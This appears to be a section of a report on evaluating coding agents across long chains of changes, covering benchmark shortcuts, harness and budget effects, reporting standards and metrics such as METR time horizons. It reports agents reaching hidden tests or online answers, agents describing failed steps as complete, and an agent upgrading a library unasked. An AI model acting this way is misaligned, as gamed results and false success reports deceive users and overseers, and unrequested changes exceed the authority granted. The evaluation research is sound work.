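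Reviewers also need to distinguish shortcuts from weak grading. Luo and colleagues describe an agent that wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file instead of the required one. The grader accepted the work, but there was no evidence that the agent had tried to deceive it.

After finding a shortcut, the evaluator has to close it without making the task impossible. In one SWE-bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues removed a solution from the Git history and confirmed that the recorded shortcut no longer worked. But in one of seven new attempts, the agent found a copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the environment. After they removed that copy too, the agent did not reach the protected material in any attempt, and it passed once without a shortcut.

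In a robotics task from another benchmark, three models had found the answer online. With internet access blocked, only one of nine new attempts passed, so the task was still possible but much harder. Luo and colleagues studied only three repairs, but these cases are enough to show that the evaluator needs to repeat the original shortcut and also run new attempts in which agents can look for other shortcuts.

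### The same model in two harnesses

Deng and colleagues ran three models on SWE-Milestone, each in its developer's own harness and in OpenHands. Costs and hours are averages per project, and the results are from March 2026.

| Model and harness | Score | Stages fully completed | Cost | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 36.29% | 11.57% | $88.22 | 2.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenHands | 38.03% | 8.46% | $75.73 | 7.54 |
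| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex CLI | 28.88% | 9.58% | $25.01 | 8.23 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenHands | 26.47% | 12.50% | $30.13 | 18.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini CLI | 24.22% | 8.37% | $12.10 | 5.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, OpenHands | 22.32% | 6.59% | $16.90 | 7.16 |

The scores differ by less than 2.5 points for each model, which could easily be chance with only seven projects. The running times differ much more. OpenHands allowed up to 3,000 steps per stage and restarted interrupted sessions automatically, so agents could keep trying when they were stuck.

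The choice of measure also affects which harness looks better. Claude Opus 4.6 had a higher score in OpenHands but fully completed more stages in Claude Code, while the reverse was true for GPT-5.3-Codex. The harness made a larger difference on DepBench's library upgrades, where GPT-5.5 did much better in Copilot CLI than in Claude Code.

### Memory and StateHarness

*StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that adds written records to Claude Code. The agent notes its current problem, its findings and decisions, related parts of the code, and approaches that have failed. The system keeps a short summary of these notes for the agent and searches for other files that an edit may affect. If the agent appears stuck, a separate session searches the full record for something the agent has overlooked.

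In October 2026, Zou and colleagues reported results for Claude Sonnet 5 on ChainSWE, a benchmark made of chains of related bugs in the same repository. The agent received all the bugs in a chain in one request. They also tested LongHorizon-Harness, which divides the work among a manager, an executor and an auditor.

| Harness | Bugs fixed | Regressions | Other consistency problems | Tokens recorded | Seconds |
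|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 35.1% | 16 | 60 | 24,900 | 300 |
| StateHarness | 39.5% | 23 | 43 | 35,300 | 383 |
| LongHorizon-Harness | 32.5% | 47 | 69 | 208,000 | 2,214 |

StateHarness fixed more bugs than Claude Code and left fewer other problems, but broke more existing tests. One faulty edit can break many tests, so the difference in regressions may come from very few mistakes. StateHarness did better in one example from sqlglot, however. Claude Code ran only the tests for the current bug, and its edit caused ten regressions. StateHarness prompted the agent to run related tests too, and the agent found a failure and narrowed its edit.

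The gains are small too. On RefactorBench, which asks for a series of restructuring changes, StateHarness raised the share of fully completed sequences from 29.4% to 35.3%. These percentages would fit 5 and 6 successes out of 17, so the gain may be a single sequence. It also can't be attributed to memory alone, because StateHarness prompts the agent to do extra checks and uses more tokens.

An agent may record a problem without fixing it. In another task, the agent noted that its compression results missed their targets and that it might need to make further adjustments, then stopped without making them.

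### Token budgets and time limits

The same token limit can restrict an agent much more in one harness than in another. In SWE-Marathon, the median run by GPT-5.5 used 0.4 million tokens in Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in Codex CLI. A limit of one million would have stopped more than half of the Codex runs. Across the benchmark, the models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens. Most of the rest was earlier material that the harness resent at each step.

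Runs that used more tokens didn't pass more often. When Desai and colleagues ranked the runs within each task by token use, the fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. An agent that is stuck will use more tokens before it fails, so this doesn't show that a larger budget is harmful.

Time limits raise similar problems. SWE-Marathon's tasks had limits of 2 to 10 hours, which the agents didn't know. Timeouts were the main cause of 31.4% of the failures that Desai and colleagues analysed. An agent that knew how long it had might have left more time for testing. Results under a time limit also depend partly on the speed of the model provider's service, so an evaluator should record steps and tokens as well as hours.

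### Memory limits and crashes

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* shows that computing resources alone can change a score. In the February 2026 study, the same Claude model attempted Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the same harness under six sets of limits on memory and processing power. With strict limits, infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of the attempts, often because the container briefly exceeded its limits. With no limits, the error rate fell to 0.5% and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

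Raising the limits to three times the recommended resources reduced the error rate to 2.1% and did not change the success rate by a statistically significant amount. Above that level, extra resources helped agents solve tasks, for example by letting them install large libraries. On 227 SWE-bench tasks, which need less memory, providing five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

Infrastructure errors can do more damage in a long sequence. If each stage had an independent 5.8% chance of such an error, about 45% of ten-stage sequences would have at least one. At an error rate of 0.5%, about 5% would. A crash may also leave half-finished edits for the next stage. The evaluator should save the files before each stage, so that it can restore them and repeat the stage after a crash.

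Anthropic advises scepticism about score differences of less than 3 points unless the setups match. Even when they do match, chance can produce differences of this size. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the run.

### What to report

To repeat an evaluation, another team needs the following information:

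| Part of the evaluation | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Benchmark version, starting commits, order of requests, and every task left out |
| Model | Exact version, effort setting, and dates of the runs |
| Harness | Version, prompts, tools, and what the agent remembers between stages |
| Limits | Time, steps, tokens, and failure reports allowed, and whether the agent knew the limits |
| Machine | Container image, guaranteed and maximum resources, and internet access |
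| Grading | Test versions, any judge model and its instructions, and how shortcuts and crashes count |
| Results | Every run, with its outcome after each stage, tokens used, and cost |

The list of omitted tasks matters even when it is short. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. The 23 omitted tasks could change a score by up to 4.6 percentage points.

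SWE-Marathon's logs are a good model for recording runs. They include the container image, the versions of the harness and agent, every action, the test result and the token counts. But Desai and colleagues ran everything with one cloud provider and don't know whether another would give the same results. FeatureLoop is a good model for recording tasks. Each task has a versioned record of its starting commit, requests, environment, tests, reference solutions and search for existing solutions. When Feng and colleagues revise a task, they keep the old version and rerun every check that the revision could affect.

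Evaluators should also publish their action logs so that others can look for shortcuts, as NIST recommends. However, the logs can reveal solutions to future models. NIST suggests sharing solution files only on request, which could also work for logs that contain solutions.

Even with all this information, another team may not be able to repeat the runs, because the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model. Evaluators should also publish the code the agent produced at every stage, so that another team can at least check the scores.

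## What the scores show about sustained work

Someone deciding whether to leave a project with an agent for months has to rely on evaluations that last hours or days. How well the results apply to those months depends on how success on one change relates to success on the next, and on which parts of a real project the evaluation leaves out.

### Recent results on whole sequences

*Multi-step SWE*, released in November 2026, has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 dependent steps on one codebase. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the Lua programming language and then updates it, version by version, to 5.5. In another, it speeds up a cryptography library one group of functions at a time. The agent has two to four hours per step, or a median of 16 hours per task, and solves the task only if it passes every step. Each model attempted every task four times:

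| Model | Attempts that solved the task | Tasks solved at least once | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 21.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 15.9% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6.5% | 15.9% | 35.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.0% | 8.7% | 24.4% |
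| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 2.9% | 5.8% | 22.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 13.9% |

Thirty-eight of the tasks were not solved by any model, including 16 of the 20 that follow a standard or tool through successive versions. Some requirements are stricter than a user's would be. In the 18 tasks about speed, the agent's code must beat the reference solution at every step, so a correct program that is slightly slower counts as a failure.

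Agents finish more of the projects in a benchmark from Replit, a platform where people build software by sending requests to an agent. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes 17 web products that grow over 241 feature requests. An agent operating a web browser carries out 544 test plans on the finished products, and a build passes only if it passes every plan for that product. The three strongest of nine models passed up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their builds passed. Across three releases of one model family, the success rate on the eight public products rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per build fell by more than half.

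ViBench grades only the finished product, so an agent can repair an early mistake without penalty. In *Multi-step SWE*, an agent that fails one step fails the whole task.

### From single steps to whole projects

If an agent completes each step with probability `p`, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all `n` steps is `pⁿ`:

| Success per step | 8 steps | 15 steps | 50 steps |
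|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 21% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 66% | 46% | 8% |
| 99% | 92% | 86% | 61% |

To have an even chance of finishing 50 steps without a failure, the agent would need to succeed on 98.6% of them.

The same calculation roughly explains ViBench's results. Its products have an average of 32 test plans each. With 98% success on each plan, an agent would pass all 32 about 52% of the time, not far from the best observed result of 65%. An improvement from about 90% to 98% on each plan would be enough to produce the rise from 3% to 53%. A modest gain in reliability on each plan can therefore produce a large gain in the overall score, and that gain matters to a user who needs the whole product to work.

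Grading errors compound in the same way, so Catasta validated the grading protocol to keep this strict score reliable.

The assumption that steps are independent clearly fails for *Multi-step SWE*. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of its steps, so if steps were independent, it would solve about 6% of the shortest tasks, which have five steps, and about 1% of those with eight. It actually solved 18.5% of all tasks. Successes and failures come in runs. Across the nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step, but 14.1% of those that followed a failed one.

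Inherited faults probably explain part of this difference. Most steps also test earlier behaviour, so a fault the agent doesn't repair makes the next step fail as well. But strong models and easy tasks supply most of the passed steps, which would produce a similar pattern even if no fault carried over. To separate the two explanations, agents would have to attempt the later steps from the reference solution, a comparison that *Multi-step SWE* leaves to future work. SWE-Maintain and Deng and colleagues' SWE-Milestone include such a comparison, and both found losses when agents built on their own code.

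Dependence between changes also lowered scores in two other benchmarks. *EvoWeb* (2026) has 320 requests for 32 web applications, and the 14 models tested did worse on requests that depended on more of the earlier ones. *ChainSWE* (2026) has chains of up to five bugs, and success per bug fell by as much as 70% at the deepest positions. A few of those failures came from tests that checked requirements the agent couldn't have inferred.

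A better estimate multiplies the chances of passing each step after passing all the earlier ones. The results of *Multi-step SWE* suggest that these chances are lowest at the start. An average of 34.9% of runs had passed everything so far in the first fifth of a task's steps, falling to 9.0% in the last fifth. So about 70% of the runs that ever failed a step had already failed one in the first fifth. In the 34 tasks that don't start from an existing program, the first step often requires a complete working system, such as a PHP interpreter whose reference solution has 37,000 lines. A low score on the whole task may reflect the difficulty of that first step more than a gradual decline over a long project.

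Multiplication also assumes that nobody corrects a mistake. In a real project, a user can notice a mistake and ask for a fix, as in FeatureLoop, where failure reports raised the success rate. But the user can't rely on the agent to point out the mistake. In a labelled sample of final reports from *Multi-step SWE*, agents described 52% of failed steps as complete without mentioning any problem. In another 26%, they named failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

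How useful an agent's report of success is depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of all its steps, but 26% of those where it reported success without naming a problem. Grok 4.7 failed 86% of all its steps and 82% of those where it made such a report, so a user could learn almost nothing from its reports.

### Compressed history, clear requests and well-tested projects

A benchmark can replay years of development in a day. One *Multi-step SWE* task takes a project from Java 6, released in 2006, to Java 25, released in 2025, in 13 steps. Over such a period, a real team would receive bug reports, lose members who understood the code, and discover that some designs were too slow in daily use, none of which happens in the replay.

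Lack of time seems to matter less. Only 12% of failed steps in *Multi-step SWE* came within five minutes of the time limit, and for six of the nine models the median failed step left more than an hour unused. Evaluators who want a replay to resemble a long project should therefore add events, such as a complaint about a feature from ten steps earlier, before they give the agent more time.

Benchmark requests are also clearer than most users' requests. Each step of *Multi-step SWE* provides or cites a document that defines the right behaviour, whereas developers' first messages in real sessions covered only about a quarter of the requirements. Agents rarely succeeded in ReqMemBench, where they had to recover the requirements from a project's past messages, though some of the tests may have rejected correct work.

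*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compares five benchmarks and finds that even those with the same label differ in the information they give the agent. One new-feature benchmark supplies the names and descriptions of the functions to write, while another gives no such hints. A team that tests agents only on the first learns little about how they would handle an ordinary request. However, most benchmarks don't let the agent ask questions, as it could with a real user, so an unclear request can make it look worse than it would be in practice.

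Repository benchmarks also need projects with working tests, and many projects have none. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (Hora, Montandon and Petrillo, 2026) examined 335 GitHub projects whose owners described them as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI tool wrote the code from descriptions of what it should do. It found tests in 52.8% of them, compared with about 90% of popular GitHub projects. An agent working without tests has fewer ways to notice that it has broken something, so its scores on well-tested projects may overstate how well it would do on projects without tests.

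This bias may be shrinking, since the share of vibe-coded projects with tests rose from 42.9% in 2025 to 72.2% in late 2026. But a project counts as having tests even if its tests cover very little of the program.

The kind of change also matters. Shayanfar and colleagues described each of 2,487 tasks by how widely the reference solution is spread across the project, how much of it is new code, and how central the affected code is. Central code is complex, changes often, or is connected to many other modules. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these properties. In 14,922 runs from April to June 2026, the tasks that agents completed tended to involve less widespread changes and less central code.

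A team that mostly changes shared, central components should therefore expect a lower success rate than the published average. Shayanfar and colleagues suggest that teams measure their own past changes in the same way and choose a benchmark with similar changes. The method can't predict success on a new request, because it needs a finished solution to measure.

Results from private company code are still scarce. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from codebases licensed from companies, involving work such as billing, taxes and moving customers between systems. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code had the highest resolution rate, 38.8%. Ten tasks are too few to show how agents perform on company code in general, and the low score could be due to harder tasks as much as to unfamiliar code.

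### Whether maintainers would accept the work

A project's maintainers may reject a patch even if it passes every test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks and decide whether they would merge each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

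Maintainers differ in their standards, so the researchers also included 47 patches by human developers that the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. The researchers used this figure as the baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it:

```
adjusted rate = model's acceptance rate / acceptance rate for human patches

example:        34% / 68% = 50%
```

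After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their benchmark score. The maintainers rejected some patches over style or project conventions, but others didn't fix the problem or broke other code.

The comparison favours the human patches in some ways. They had already gone through review and revision, whereas the agents had one attempt and no feedback. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human patches. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches, and suggests that better instructions or a round of comments could fix many of the problems. But the maintainers ignored the usual requirement to include new tests, which made acceptance easier for the agents.

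The models are also old, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, so the gap may be larger or smaller for the models of late 2026. The study found weak evidence that the gap was growing by about 10 points a year, but the trend was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only models that had been the best at their release.

The patches were also small, with the human versions changing about 17 lines on average. In a long sequence, maintainers might reject an early change that five later ones depend on, and the agent would then have to rework all of them. None of the continuous evaluations described so far includes a human reviewer who can reject a change.

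Even acceptable patches wouldn't show whether an agent saves time. In early 2025, when the best models could already complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI.

### Deployment, other people and permission

Repository tests normally cover only the work done before anyone uses the software. A team also has to release it, move existing data, watch for faults, pay for the servers and undo a release that goes wrong. In 56 of the 69 tasks in *Multi-step SWE*, the agent could connect to nothing except the model, so it couldn't have done any of this. The isolation does keep the results repeatable and stop agents from looking up solutions.

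Testing for one more kind of problem can greatly change the result. In VulnBump, most of the unaided agent's failures came from leaving security vulnerabilities in place, which the projects' ordinary tests did not detect. Similarly, CrossSWE's tests detect incompatible changes between repositories that testing each repository separately could miss. Colleagues remain harder to include in an evaluation because they negotiate, change their minds and make mistakes.

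Tests also rarely show whether the agent stayed within its authority. In one *Multi-step SWE* task, GPT-6 Astra upgraded the Guice library from version 2.0 to 5.1 without being asked. It lost marks for the step only because the upgrade changed how the program handled two web requests, which made tests fail. In another run, an agent made the same upgrade, compared the program with the original, noticed the difference and reversed the change.

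It is debatable whether the upgrade exceeded the agent's authority, since the task was to modernise an old program and the instructions may have allowed it. One example also can't show how often agents exceed their authority. An evaluator who wants to measure this should state the limits in the request, for example that the agent may edit the code but not upgrade libraries or publish anything. A program can then check the action log and the changed files for violations, which the evaluator can report separately from the test results.

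### Measuring task length in human hours

Repository benchmarks measure task length in stages, lines of code or days of history, which are hard to compare across projects. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* instead uses the time a human expert needs. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works.

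To calculate the horizon, researchers pay experts to do the tasks, run the agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results:

```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))
```

Here `t` is the time the task takes a human, `h` is the model's 50% horizon, and `β` determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When `t` equals `h`, the formula gives a 50% chance of success.

In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same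 article, the length of task that models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

If such figures are extended to a project of several months, the result depends almost entirely on the assumed curve. For example, a model with a horizon of 40 hours might attempt a project that would take a person 13 weeks. If the chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every hour, the model's chance of success would halve with every week, and it would succeed about once in 8,000 attempts. With the formula above and a `β` of 0.7, chosen only for illustration, it would succeed about 7% of the time. Both curves give 50% at one week, and only results on much longer tasks could show which is more accurate.

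The assumption of a constant risk looks doubtful even for shorter tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate therefore came mostly from differences between tasks rather than from chance on each attempt.

The human times are uncertain too. In January 2026, according to METR (2026), the suite had 228 tasks, including 31 that were at least eight hours long. Experts had completed only 5 of those 31, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. In a March analysis of the statistical model, METR (2026) judged that one possible correction could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. These figures predate the November tasks.

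The experts also had little prior knowledge of each task, like a new employee or a contractor. Someone who knows the project well might finish much faster, so a one-week horizon doesn't mean an agent can replace a week of an experienced maintainer's work.

*How to game the METR plot* raises a different objection. Many of the tasks in the most important range were cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning work, which AI companies train their models to do. That range had only 14 tasks, so one or two more successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. The larger suite makes each task less influential, but models may still improve most on the kinds of task that companies train for.

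METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. By the same reasoning, a sequence of 15 changes to a repository is one long task only if later changes depend on what the agent learned or built earlier.

A time horizon puts many kinds of task on one scale, but it doesn't measure how well an agent builds on its own earlier code. Testing an agent on a sequence of changes measures that directly. However, the 16 hours in *Multi-step SWE* are a limit on the agent's time, so they can't be compared with a 16-hour horizon. An evaluator could connect the two methods by having experts complete a few of the sequences and recording how long each stage takes them.

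### Work without automatic checks

A program can check whether an export function uses semicolons, but it can't check a research plan or a management decision in the same way. There is only weak evidence that agents that succeed on repository tasks also succeed at such work.

METR's November tasks included some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports a similar result from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. Six models attempted tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

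These results show that strong coding models can still fall short of the human standard on judgement. The models that do best on repositories might still be the best at judgement, in which case coding scores would be informative about it. Testing this would require scores for many models on both kinds of work.

Some evidence suggests that FeatureLoop results carry over to other long tasks. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending machine business for a year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, GPT-5.6 Sol with $9,619 and Grok 4.6 with $9,047, the same order as on FeatureLoop. But three models would match by chance one time in six, and a program can check a bank balance, just as it can check FeatureLoop results. The matching order is therefore weak evidence about work that needs human judgement.

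A high repository score may not predict how well an agent performs even in other programming work. Shayanfar and colleagues cite research in which models optimised for one coding benchmark improved only a little on others. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. A company that wants an agent for design reviews or customer negotiations should test it on those tasks, whatever its repository score.

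### How quickly benchmarks stop distinguishing models

The first models tested on SWE-bench solved fewer than 2% of the tasks in October 2023. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.00%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.40% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.20%. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because the scores are so close to the maximum.

Claude Opus 5's score of 97% is also higher than a model could reach by passing only the sound tasks. OpenAI had found material faults in 82 of the 500 tasks, so Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones, perhaps with the help of contamination. Near the maximum, a difference between two models' scores may reflect which faulty tasks each one passes.

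Sequences of changes leave more room for improvement, as the 38 unsolved tasks in *Multi-step SWE* show, but scores on them can rise very quickly. Suppose an agent has completed the first step of an eight-step task. If it passes each remaining step 70% of the time, it will finish about 8% of such tasks. At 90% it will finish 48%, and at 95%, 70%. An evaluator who publishes only the final success rate could see almost no progress for several model releases and then a sudden jump.

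Publishing the success rate for each step would reveal the improvement earlier. Catasta keeps nine of ViBench's 17 products private, which also helps because a rise in scores on only the public products could be a sign of contamination. Longer sequences postpone the problem further, but they cost more to run and need tests that are even more reliable.
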